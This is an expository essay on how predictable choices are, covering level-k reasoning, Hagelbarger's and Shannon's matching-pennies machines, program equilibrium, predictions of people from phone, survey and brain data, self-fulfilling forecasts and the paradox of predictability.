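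In games that people meet for the first time, the errors are larger and follow a recognisable pattern. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. The average cannot exceed 100, so it makes no sense to pick a number above 67. If nobody does, the average cannot exceed 67, so it makes no sense to pick above 45. Repeating this argument rules out every number except zero, so the equilibrium is for everyone to pick zero. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran this game in the 1990s, the average first guess was about 37. Two thirds of that is about 25, so a player who had reasoned all the way to zero would have lost to someone who stopped early.

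Level-k reasoning is the best-known replacement for equilibrium in such cases. A level-0 player picks without thinking about the others, so the average level-0 guess is 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22. Nagel found clusters of guesses near 33 and 22, and hardly any at zero. The theory still assumes that people pursue the prize, but no longer that they reason about each other without limit.

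For the penalty, the theory predicts a definite move for every player above level 0, whereas equilibrium gives only probabilities. A level-0 kicker shoots left half the time. The best reply, as we saw, is to dive left, so a level-1 keeper does that. A level-2 kicker expects this and shoots right, a level-3 keeper dives right, and a level-4 kicker shoots left. But researchers can't work out a player's level from the payoffs. They have to estimate it from how people have played before, and a level that fits one game may not fit the next.

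Machine learning takes this reliance on data further. In 2025, Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues published a study of more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. A neural network trained on those decisions predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did. Simplifying the network revealed part of the reason, which is that people reason about their opponents less well when the payoff table is complicated. The network still takes payoffs as its input, so it predicts from what people want to gain, but it has also learned how their reasoning typically falls short.

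### Machines that play against habits

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both play at random with equal odds, and each wins half the time. A player who wins more than half the time in the long run must have found a pattern in the other's choices. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories each built a machine to look for such patterns in their colleagues' choices. Hagelbarger's abstract for *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) gives the practical motive that a computer that adjusts itself to a changing environment might be valuable to the telephone industry, which has many customers with changing needs.

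The memory of both machines consisted of electrical relays, so they could store very little. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, reconstructed how they worked. Hagelbarger's machine, which tried to match the other player's coin, described its situation by three facts:

- whether it had won the play before last
- whether it had then repeated its choice or switched
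- whether it had won that last play

Each fact has two possible values, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The machine kept a counter for each state. After each play in that state, the counter went up by one if repeating would have won and down by one if switching would have won. It stopped at +3 and −3, so that old evidence did not pile up. If a player changed her habits, four plays in the same state were enough to reverse the machine's advice.

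The machine also recorded whether it had won its last two plays in the current state. If it had won both, it followed the counter. If it had won one, it followed the counter with odds of three to one. If it had lost both, it played at random. The last rule is sensible because an opponent who has worked out the machine's method cannot exploit random play.

Shannon's machine was simpler and used about half as many relays. It used the same eight states, but defined them from the opponent's side, and stored only what she had done the last two times each state occurred. Suppose she won, then switched and lost. If she had switched again both of the last two times this happened, the machine predicted that she would switch now. If she had switched once and repeated once, it played at random.

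The two inventors' colleagues connected the machines through a third that acted as umpire. Over several thousand games, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues programmed both machines on a modern computer and got almost the same result, an average of 55.8 to 44.2 after 100 plays. At 50 plays, Shannon's machine was only slightly ahead because neither had much in its memory yet. Their new program, which searches the whole game for earlier stretches that resemble the latest moves, beat each machine by about 113 to 87 over 200 plays.

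A program from 2019 did better still against people. It combined a model of how many steps ahead players reason, closely related to level-k, with a method for revising that model after every move, and it beat 27 of 30 volunteers. If each match had been an even contest, the chance of winning 27 or more would have been about four in a million. Volunteers who tossed a real coin to choose each move would have had an even chance against the program, so their losses show how hard it is to choose randomly in one's head.

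Language models, which are programs trained on text, also produce poor random numbers. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested whether they use random choices when a game calls for them. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7, and in each of seven rounds both players secretly send out one horse they have not used yet. The faster horse earns a point, and equal horses share it. If your opponent picks at random, each of your horses is equally likely to meet each of theirs, so every order you could choose does equally well on average, and random play by both sides is an equilibrium. Before every move, the system privately offered each model a randomly chosen horse, so the model only had to decide whether to accept it.

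Five models played ten tournaments against each opponent under three sets of instructions. One set included the Chinese story of Tian Ji, who won a horse race by clever matching, and encouraged the models to win smartly. Another contained only the rules, and the third stated that random choice was the equilibrium. Yang compared how well each model's moves fitted two hypotheses, that it tended to take the random horse it was offered and that it ignored the offer. The two weaker models ignored the offer under all three sets of instructions, and one of them kept sending out its fastest horse early. The stronger models took the random horse much more often when they were told that random choice was the equilibrium. After reading the Tian Ji story, one of the stronger models, o4-mini, correctly guessed that random play was the equilibrium but then rejected the idea because it suspected that the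 answer had to be more complicated.

Against weaker opponents, the stronger models stopped randomising and exploited the others' patterns. This was reasonable, because random play guarantees an even result but exploiting a predictable opponent can do better. It also makes the scores harder to interpret, since a model may not play randomly either because it has misunderstood the game or because it has understood its opponent. Ten tournaments per pairing is a small sample, and all five models date from the first half of 2025, so newer models may well behave differently.

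### When it pays to be predictable

A kicker does worse if the keeper knows where he will shoot, but in some other games a player gains by letting people know exactly what she will do. The economist Thomas Schelling made this a central theme of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will identify him to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper can predict that the victim will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper if he has nothing to confess. The kidnapper could then reveal the act if the victim talked, so he can predict the victim's silence and safely let him go.

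Schelling's point also applies to the petrol stations. Suppose the owner of A signs a contract, enforceable in court, to charge whatever B charges. B's owner now earns 3 if he charges the high price and 1 if he charges the low one, so he charges the high price. A's profit also rises from 1 to 3, because its owner gave up what had been her dominant move. Drivers pay more as a result. The contract works only if B's owner is sure that she will keep to it. If B charged the high price, she would earn 4 by undercutting it, so a promise she could quietly break would leave both stations charging the low price.

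The contract makes her as predictable as the casino dealer. But she wrote her rule for her own purposes, while the dealer's was imposed on him by the casino for its purposes. By next Monday she will no longer be able to choose her price, as she intended when she signed.

Computer programs can make commitments that people find difficult, because other programs can read their code. Suppose each owner lets a program set the price, and each program can read the other's text first. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither owner can gain by replacing their own. His simplest example amounts to this instruction: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, charge the high price; otherwise charge the low price." If both owners use it, each earns 3. If one owner switches to any other program, the rival's program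 charges the low price, and the owner who switched can earn at most 1. Both owners charging the high price is therefore an equilibrium, which it was not when they chose prices separately.

This solution is brittle, since a single extra space in one program makes the texts differ and lowers both prices. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a program that charges the high price if it can prove that the other program will charge the high price against it. Two such programs will both charge the high price even if their texts differ, although each one's choice depends on the other's. Let P be the statement that both will charge the high price. If there were a proof of P, each program would find it and charge the high price, so P would be true. This conditional is provable in the programs' own logic, and by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if P is provable,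 then P" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both programs find it.

Searching for proofs is slow, and in 2019 Caspar Oesterheld described a method that uses simulation instead. His program charges the high price outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the rival's program responding to it and charges whatever price the rival would. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but every level has a 5 per cent chance of stopping, so the chain ends after about twenty levels on average. The innermost program charges the high price, and all the others copy it. A rival that always charges the low price is met with the low price 95 per cent of the time and earns 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 on average, compared with the 3 it could have earned by charging the high price.

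Oesterheld's program contains a random element, but two copies of it always charge each other the high price. With Tennenholtz's and Bárász's programs, anyone with both texts and enough computing time can work out both prices in advance. Premise 1 is fully true of those programs, and that is why an owner would choose one.

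## Predicting people from recorded behaviour and brain activity

Nobody can publish the rules that govern a person the way a petrol station owner can publish the program that sets her prices. Researchers can still predict people from records, as Shannon's machine did from its opponent's last few choices. They now use phone data, surveys, experiments and brain scans, and they report success rates such as 93 or 60 per cent. To interpret these figures, readers need to know how often a simple guess would have been right and how high the success rate could have been.

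### How to read a success rate

Suppose a scientist predicts which of two buttons people will press and is right 60 per cent of the time. If people press each button equally often, the base rate is 50 per cent, so she improves on it by ten points. Information theory measures how much she has learned. It takes one bit of information to settle a choice between two equally likely options. After a forecast with a 0.6 chance of being right, the remaining uncertainty is:

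−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits

Her forecast therefore supplied about 0.03 of the one bit she needed, compared with 0.53 at 90 per cent success. Although she still knows very little about any single press, even 0.03 bits can be valuable. If she could bet on the button at even money, her average profit would be 20 per cent of her stake, far more than a card counter's.

People's inconsistency also makes them harder to predict. Suppose people who take a survey twice, two weeks apart, give the same answer 80 per cent of the time. A method that matches 68 per cent of their answers is 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. This ratio can make a method look better than it is because it doesn't subtract the base rate. If the most common answer to each question is right 56 per cent of the time, always guessing that answer scores 70 per cent on the same scale. A person's consistency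 also doesn't set an absolute limit on accuracy, because someone who knows that a respondent lost her job between the two surveys might predict her second answers better than her first answers do.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a theory with both a naive guess and the best possible forecast. Their measure, completeness, is the share of the achievable improvement that the theory delivers:

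completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

They estimate the lowest achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts that a person will respond as other people did in exactly the same situation. The table below gives their results for the best theory they tested on each problem. The error for games is the share of wrong predictions, and the error for the other two problems is the average squared error.

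| What people did | Naive guess | Theory | Lookup table | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cash value on a lottery | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Chose a move in an unfamiliar game | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Made up the eighth toss of a "random" coin sequence | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The theory for lotteries is nearly complete, but its predictions are typically off by about 8 units, because the 179 students in the data valued the same lottery differently and the theory gives one value for all of them. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three types by their answers to five other lotteries, the lookup table's error fell to about 55. So the lowest achievable error depends on what the predictor knows about each person. For the coin sequences, even the lookup table barely beats a guess of 50 per cent, so knowing a person's last seven invented tosses barely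 helps to predict the next.

Completeness scores a theory at its best-fitting settings. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends the measure to all the settings a theory allows, so a theory scores lower if many of those settings fit badly. This avoids giving a theory credit merely for being flexible.

### Where people are and how their lives turn out

The best-known high figure for predictability comes from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), in which Chaoming Song and colleagues followed 50,000 mobile phone users hour by hour for 14 weeks, using the positions of the towers that handled their calls. From the order in which a user visited places, they estimated the entropy, which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about where the user will be next. Someone who moved at random among 64 places would have an entropy of 6 bits. The typical user's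 entropy was about 0.8 bits, equivalent to a random choice between fewer than two places.

A result called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a limit on success. If *S* is the entropy, *N* the number of places and Π the highest possible success rate, then:

*S* = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1)

With *S* = 0.8 and *N* = 64, Π is about 0.93. The limit was about as high for people who travelled widely, levelling off at 0.93 once a person's typical range exceeded 10 kilometres, according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025). *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) reports that another team found a limit of 0.85 for the population of Haiti after the 2010 earthquake.

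No method had correctly predicted people's whereabouts 93 per cent of the time. Song's team guessed that each user would be in their usual place for that hour of the week, and was right about 70 per cent of the time. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* also cites a next-location predictor that was right about 50 per cent of the time on other data. The 93 per cent limit may itself be too low. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that the method used to estimate it tends to overestimate entropy when the record is short, which makes people look less predictable than they are.

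A more important objection is that people mostly stay where they are. Someone who goes to work in the morning and comes home in the evening changes place twice in 24 hours. Always predicting "the same place as an hour ago" is right 22 times out of 24 (92 per cent) but misses both journeys. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) argues that the high limits largely reflect this, and proposes predicting where a person goes next instead of where she will be in the next hour.

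Song's team measured how regular people's habits were, without any information about why people had them. A commuter goes to the same office each morning because she works there. If she changes jobs, a model with only her phone record will keep predicting that she will go to the old office until it has enough new data, whereas a friend who has heard about the new job will predict correctly on the first day.

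Predictions about the course of people's lives have been much less successful. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when their children were 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether it was evicted. The teams had almost 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. Salganik and colleagues scored the forecasts on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. A score of 0 meant a forecast was no better than predicting the average for every family, and 1 meant it was perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, and a simple model with four variables did almost as well.

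Base rates explain why Salganik's team did not just count correct answers. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that only 6 per cent of families in the training data were evicted. Predicting "no eviction" for all of them would therefore be right 94 per cent of the time, which is the base rate, but would be useless to anyone trying to help the families at risk.

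Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study to find out why the forecasts were so poor, and suggest in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) that the causes they found may apply widely. An obvious difficulty is that six years passed between the last data and the outcomes. In any case, the low scores are weak evidence about choice, because landlords decide on evictions and employers decide on layoffs, so a family may be unable to prevent an outcome even if nobody could have predicted it.

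### Choices in experiments and surveys

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to predict individual choices across much of experimental psychology. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and used the text to fine-tune Llama, a language model from Meta. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next response from the instructions and what they have seen and done so far.

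Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average score implies that it assigned a probability of about 64 per cent (a geometric mean) to people's responses, compared with 57 per cent for older models designed for particular experiments and 56 per cent for Llama without this training. It did better than the older models in all but one experiment. It also did better than the other models when a familiar task about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets, and when a third option was added to a gambling task.

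Binz and colleagues could estimate a consistency ceiling for only two of the experiments. Centaur exceeded the ceiling in both because it used participants' earlier choices in the session, which the ceiling does not account for. When Centaur had to predict each response separately, it reached roughly half the ceiling.

Most published criticism of Centaur concerns the claim that it is a step towards a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models only behaviour, because it proposes no mechanism for thought. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that successful prediction is not explanation. In tests described in the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the model's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues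 (2026) gave other language models a description of one standard learning task. Without any training on the task, these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, which suggests that a good fit doesn't require a mind like ours.

Other critics ask what information Centaur uses, which matters more here. If it could predict people's choices from the order of their button presses alone, it would not be using their reasons at all. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. When they replaced the instructions with a command to answer "J" every time, Centaur still predicted what people had chosen better than the older models did in all four tasks. When they removed everything except the choices, it still did better in two. Its accuracy fell in every condition, however, so it had been using some of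 the information they removed.

In a broader test, Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and hid different parts of the text in 27 experiments. When they replaced what participants had seen and the results of their choices with meaningless placeholders, the models lost 75.7 per cent of what they had learned and did worse than chance. Models of this kind therefore depend on many of the facts that gave participants their reasons, such as which option had just paid out. They could still predict from those facts without representing anyone as having a reason.

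Centaur's training data doesn't link a person's choices across experiments. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, had 591 people each do several of twelve tasks and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from her behaviour in another. Given a person's record from a different kind of task, the model assigned her actual choices about risk or delay an average probability of about 49 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for Centaur. Part of this gain depended on having the right person's record, so people carry some tendencies from task to task, but the gain is small.

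Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave their predictor much richer information about each person. In a 2024 study, an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then read each transcript and answered a long social survey as that person would. It matched about 69 per cent of people's answers. The people themselves repeated 81 per cent of their answers two weeks later, so the model did 85 per cent as well as they did. *The AI interviewer* describes the simulations as nearly as reliable as the participants. However, simulations that used only demographic facts such as age, race and political leaning scored 71 per cent on the same scale, so the interviews added only 14 points.

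Later tests have been less favourable. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of survey participants from many of their earlier answers and compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between twins and people averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. The detailed personal data helped predict how people would differ from one another, but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers.

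Of the predictors of behaviour described here, Park's relied most on people's reasons. The interviewer asked participants about their experiences and opinions, and many must have explained why they held those opinions. Since the simulation drew on these two-hour interviews, it would be odd to treat its success as evidence that the participants didn't make up their own minds.

### Brain activity before a decision

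Brain studies seem more threatening because they appear to bypass people's reasons. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to watch a spot circle a clock face, flick a wrist whenever they felt like it, and then report where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow build-up of activity, called the readiness potential, which began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. The reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Many readers concluded that the brain decides to move before the person is aware of the decision.

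The readiness potential is too faint to see reliably in a single recording, so Libet's team lined up about 40 recordings by the moment of movement and averaged the activity before it. The average shows what usually comes before a movement, but Libet did not predict any movements. Predicting a movement requires knowing how often one follows when the signal starts to rise, and the average leaves out every rise that wasn't followed by a movement.

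Chun Siong Soon and colleagues came closer to a real prediction in 2008. Fourteen people in a brain scanner pressed a left or a right button whenever they liked. A computer program used patterns of activity in two brain regions to predict their choices up to seven seconds before they were aware of deciding, and it was right about 60 per cent of the time. That accuracy corresponds to about 0.03 of the one bit of information needed to determine each choice. In 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska found that in a similar task a program could do about as well using only a person's previous button presses. Some of the brain activity Soon's team found may therefore have reflected the same poor randomising that the matching-pennies machines exploited.

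Itzhak Fried and colleagues obtained stronger results in 2011 by recording from single neurons in epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They could distinguish activity 700 milliseconds before a reported urge from earlier activity with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Brain recordings can therefore allow more than 60 per cent accuracy, although Fried's forecasts covered less than a second and Soon's covered several seconds.

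In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation of Libet's signal. In their model, brain activity *x* drifts randomly, and the person moves when it reaches a threshold. In each short time step Δ*t*, it changes by:

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + random noise

*I* is a weak, constant input from the instruction to move at some point, and *k* makes activity leak away, so *x* settles below the threshold and crosses it only when a chance run of upward noise carries it over. Averaging many trials aligned to the moment of crossing gives a smooth rise before it that looks like the readiness potential, even though nothing had been decided when the rise began. For most of the build-up, the noise could still have gone the other way and produced no movement.

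Schurger's team tested the model by sometimes interrupting participants with a click and asking them to respond as fast as possible. When people responded unusually quickly, their brain activity had already been drifting in the direction of the readiness potential before the click. They could not have been preparing for a click they did not expect, so the drift must sometimes occur without a decision to move. Jake Gavenas and colleagues (2024) showed that simulated networks of neurons can also produce slow build-ups from spontaneous fluctuations.

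On this explanation, the start of the readiness potential does not mark a hidden decision. Some people may find that no more comforting, since random noise is not a reason either. But Libet's participants had no reason to prefer one moment to another, so letting chance settle the timing was a sensible way to follow the instruction, much as a penalty taker with no reason to favour either side might toss a coin.

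Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) compared arbitrary choices with choices that mattered. Participants saw the names of two charities and pressed a button to choose one. In some trials, the chosen charity could win a $1,000 donation, while in others both charities would get $500 whichever button they pressed. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent, or at least much weaker, before the deliberate ones. Ratings that participants had given the charities beforehand predicted the deliberate choices better than the readiness potential did. These ratings were a good guide, especially when one charity had scored much higher than the other.

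In 2019, however, Michael Nann and colleagues recorded a readiness potential before a serious decision, in two people about to make a 192-metre bungee jump. But the jumpers had presumably decided to jump before they reached the edge, and the exact moment they jumped may have been as arbitrary as the timing of a wrist flick. Deliberate choices may also have early signals that scalp electrodes miss, so Maoz's result doesn't show that such choices are unpredictable from brain activity.

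### From the laboratory to life in general

Some people conclude from findings like these that human behaviour in general is predictable. They compare psychology with physics, where nobody thinks falling objects are unpredictable just because a physicist without wind measurements can't say where a leaf will land in a gale. They argue that if psychologists predict people well whenever they control the circumstances, their failures elsewhere must also come from missing information.

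Critics reply that physicists make claims about particular systems under stated conditions and accept that some systems are unpredictable in practice. A typical experiment on people holds most influences constant and lets them choose between two or three buttons. If the experimenter asked them to write an original story instead, she could predict little of what they would write. Knowing how each influence works by itself might not tell her how the influences work together.

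John Stuart Mill compared the study of human nature to the study of tides. Scientists know how the sun and moon affect tides, but local winds and the shape of the sea floor can make the forecast for a particular harbour inaccurate. He thought human conduct was just as subject to causes as the tides, but that a science of it could make only approximate predictions.

The studies above support the critics on what researchers can currently claim. Fudenberg and colleagues' theory of play in games was 68 per cent complete for one set of games and 97 per cent complete for another. In the second set, one move was much better than the rest against an opponent who plays at random. An experimenter can therefore make people look more predictable by her choice of games. In Oh and Gobet's tests, all fourteen trained models predicted new participants in familiar experiments better than the best untrained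 model did, but only three beat it in 18 unfamiliar experiments.

Accurate prediction does not always require control, though. List's friends predict his drink in an ordinary restaurant, and Song's team could often predict where people would be on a weekday morning. Both predictions concern recurring situations and include little detail. The poor forecasts in the Fragile Families Challenge concerned events years ahead, and circumstances changed in the meantime.

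Forecasts may still fail because information is missing, as the physics comparison suggests. Extra information about the individual improved predictions of lottery values and of choices across tasks, as we would expect if missing information is part of the problem. But none of these studies had anything close to the complete rules and inputs in premise 1. To conclude from their modest success rates that perfect prediction is possible, we would have to assume that the remaining errors also come from missing information. That assumption is close to determinism itself, and the success rates cannot establish it.

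## When the prediction reaches the one it is about

The volunteers in Chun Siong Soon's brain-scanning study were never told which button the program predicted they would press. If someone had told them in time, they could have pressed the other one. A forecast that reaches the person it is about also influences what she does, so the forecaster has to predict that influence too.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

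In the 1920s and 1930s, the economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes leaves London on the train to Dover with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. He expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and catch him at Dover, so he gets off early, at Canterbury, and Moriarty's train goes past. A cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and stopped at Canterbury. A cleverer Holmes would have foreseen that and stayed on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern joked that the weaker thinker might as well surrender at Victoria Station. His serious point was that economists cannot simply assume that everybody has perfect foresight, because each person's forecast depends on everyone else's. He also doubted that anyone could publish a reliable forecast of the economy, since people would act on it and change the result. (He and John von Neumann later solved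 the chase by giving each man a mixed strategy.)

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to the doubt about published forecasts, and so did Herbert Simon in a separate paper on elections. If a forecaster knows how people will react, she can allow for the reaction before she publishes. Suppose a pollster knows that if she announces a vote share of *f* for a candidate, he will get 0.66 − 0.2*f*, because some of his supporters stay at home when they think he is winning comfortably. If she announces 0.60, he gets 0.54. If she announces 0.54 instead, he gets 0.552. She needs a number that leads to itself:

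- *f* = 0.66 − 0.2*f*
- 1.2*f* = 0.66
- *f* = 0.55

If she announces 0.55, he gets 0.66 − 0.11 = 0.55, and the forecast comes true.

Such a number always exists if small changes in the announcement make only small changes to the result. If the pollster moved her announcement gradually from 0 to 1, the result couldn't be lower than the announcement at 0 or higher than it at 1, so the two would have to be equal at some point.

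Finding that number is harder than proving it exists. If the candidate's supporters react more strongly than the pollster thinks, and the true formula is 0.66 − 0.3*f*, her announcement of 0.55 leads to a share of 0.495, which means she predicted the wrong winner in a two-way race.

Sometimes any of several forecasts of the same event would come true if announced. If a respected analyst announces that a shaky bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If she announces that it is safe, they may leave their money there and the bank may survive. She can then influence the outcome as well as predict it. The pollster has no such influence if 0.55 is the only forecast that would come true once announced. Her forecast also leaves the voters' choices intact in one important respect, because it comes true only through their decisions to vote or stay at home.

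The method fails where the reaction jumps. Suppose the candidate gets 0.45 if the pollster announces more than half, and 0.55 if she announces half or less. Whatever she announces will be wrong. Machines with only two possible outputs can jump in the same way. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red when fed the prediction "green" and green when fed "red". It has no colour between the two, so a forecaster has no correct prediction to feed it.

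Ismael's box contains nothing random, so predicting a probability instead of a colour would not help. It would help with a box that contained a random element and flashed green with probability 1 − *p* whenever someone announced a probability *p* of green. For that box, an announcement of one half would be correct.

### The paradox of predictability

A machine like this is a counterpredictive device, and it creates a puzzle that the philosopher Michael Scriven made well known in 1965. In a deterministic world, the earlier state of things and the laws together fix which light will flash, so someone who knew both and could calculate well enough should be able to name the colour in advance. But if she has to tell the box her prediction, she will be wrong whichever colour she names. A deterministic world could contain such a box. Ismael notes that a simple deterministic program can take in a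 prediction of 0 or 1 and print the other digit.

Scriven concluded that human behaviour is in some way essentially unpredictable, because he thought the available information must imply either a false prediction about a contrary person or no prediction at all. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, show that the information can imply a true prediction that the predictor can't announce. Suppose she must say whether a box will flash red or green, and the box is wired to flash the colour she doesn't say. She realises that any answer she announces will be wrong, and her habit in such cases is to say "red". Anyone who knows her habit and the wiring, including her, can work out that the box will flash green. She can write that answer on a slip of paper and keep it in her pocket, but she can't announce it without making it false.

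Lewis and Richardson, in a 1966 reply to Scriven, thought the paradox depended on speed of calculation. In Scriven's own version, the contrary person has the same information as the predictor, works out her prediction without being told it, and does the opposite. To predict him, she has to work through his calculation, which includes hers. Lewis and Richardson objected that Scriven had no right to assume that both could finish. Either can finish given enough time compared with the other, but it doesn't follow that both can have enough at once.

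This is a good objection to Scriven's version, but it doesn't apply to Ismael's box, which calculates nothing. If the predictor has to announce a colour at noon and the box flashes at one minute past, a faster computer doesn't help her. She could win if she were allowed to wait until the box no longer had time to respond. But Rummens and Cuypers point out that this makes prediction rather meaningless, so they fix a time for the announcement.

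Their own diagnosis relies on the difference between an external observer and an embedded predictor. Let *P* be the colour the embedded predictor announces and *A* the colour that flashes. In a deterministic world, the initial state fixes both *P* and *A*, because the announcement is a physical event too. The embedded predictor is right only if *P* equals *A*, and determinism can't guarantee this, because it fixes each value without requiring the two to match. An external observer's forecast is not an event in that world, so she can set it equal to *A* without affecting anything there.

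On this account, it is surprising that anyone inside the world can predict anything. Rummens and Cuypers answer that we can often ignore the effect of our own activity. An astronomer's computer exerts a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but the pull is too small to spoil her forecast of its orbit. The effect can't be ignored with the box, because its maker has connected its behaviour directly to the forecast. If he reversed the connection so that the box flashed whatever colour someone announced, every announcement would come true.

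In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst accepts that the paradox arises only if the prediction is a physical event, but he doesn't think this explains it. He wants to know why a predictor who has the laws, the past and unlimited computing power can't exist in the same world as a working box that receives her predictions. Ismael's explanation is that determinism holds for the world as a whole and doesn't guarantee such a predictor, because nobody inside the world can know everything that fixes a later event. In Newton's physics, a list of facts about the past settles what happens next only if the list is complete, since a body missing from it could interfere. Someone inside the world can keep adding facts to her list, but she can't learn from them that it is complete. In relativity, influences that have not yet reached her can still reach the box before it flashes, as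 with the star that flared without warning and kept Mary outdoors.

Dorst objects that the predictor doesn't need to know these things if she can guess them, because a correct guess about the total state would bring the paradox back. He imagines that Avi has guessed the laws and the state of the world at a past moment. Her colleague Trey plans to calculate what her guess implies about a box and then feed the result into it. If Trey calculates correctly and the box works, Avi's guess must be wrong, however she revises it. Dorst finds it very strange that Trey's plans should count against a guess about the past. He also describes a toy universe, a grid of cells with simple rules and clearly labelled edges, whose inhabitants could visit every cell and work out the universe's total state at some past moment.

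His solution is to adopt a Humean view, named after David Hume, on which the laws are patterns in everything that ever happens. Trey's use of the box then helps determine the laws, which guarantees that Avi guessed them wrongly. Ismael proposed this solution in 2016 and later gave it up. Dorst concedes that it works only if future events don't yet exist, a view that seems to conflict with relativity.

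It may also be unnecessary. Dorst reports that Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin argue that we need no explanation, because a correct predictor and a working box that receives her prediction are logically impossible together. This reply looks stronger when we apply it to Avi. In a deterministic world, the past state fixes both what Avi guesses and what Trey does. Trey's plan is evidence about the past because the past produced it. No possible past leads both to Avi describing it correctly and to a working box that contradicts what follows from her description, so no influence from the future is needed to make her guess wrong.

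In 2021, Victor Gijsbers traced the paradox to undecidability, where no general method of calculation can settle the matter (the halting problem is the standard example). In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), Rummens replies that Gijsbers has found a technically correct case, but that undecidability is not the source of every case. If a predictor says "red" by default, everyone can calculate what will happen, but she still can't make a correct announcement.

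So the paradox gives us no reason to doubt determinism, since the laws fix the colour in every version of the case. It does affect premise 1, which holds that anyone with a system's rules and inputs can compute its outputs in advance. One of the box's inputs is the announcement, so the predictor doesn't have all the inputs until she has decided what to say. Once she has decided, she can compute the output correctly. Premise 1 is therefore true of the box, provided that the predictor doesn't also have to give the box her answer.

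### Accepting or rejecting a forecast

Donald MacKay, a physicist who turned to studying the brain, thought that these difficulties left room for free choice in a deterministic world. In an argument he made from 1960 on, a scientist has a complete description of your brain and can work out what you will choose. If you believed her description, your brain would change, and the description would no longer be accurate. She could write a different one that would be accurate if you believed it, as the pollster does with 0.55, but it would be wrong if you didn't. MacKay concluded that there is no description of your coming choice that you would be correct to accept and mistaken to reject. He called the choice "logically indeterminate" for you until you make it, even if your brain works like a machine.

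Rummens and Cuypers think MacKay's standard for truth is too strict. He required a true prediction to remain true whether or not its subject hears or believes it. He accepted that no statement about a future human action would then be true or false, but they find this notion of truth highly implausible. His argument is also much better suited to a complete description of a brain than to a rough forecast. List's friends can tell him that he won't order alcohol, and they will probably be right whether or not he believes them. He would be mistaken to reject their prediction, even though what he orders is his choice.

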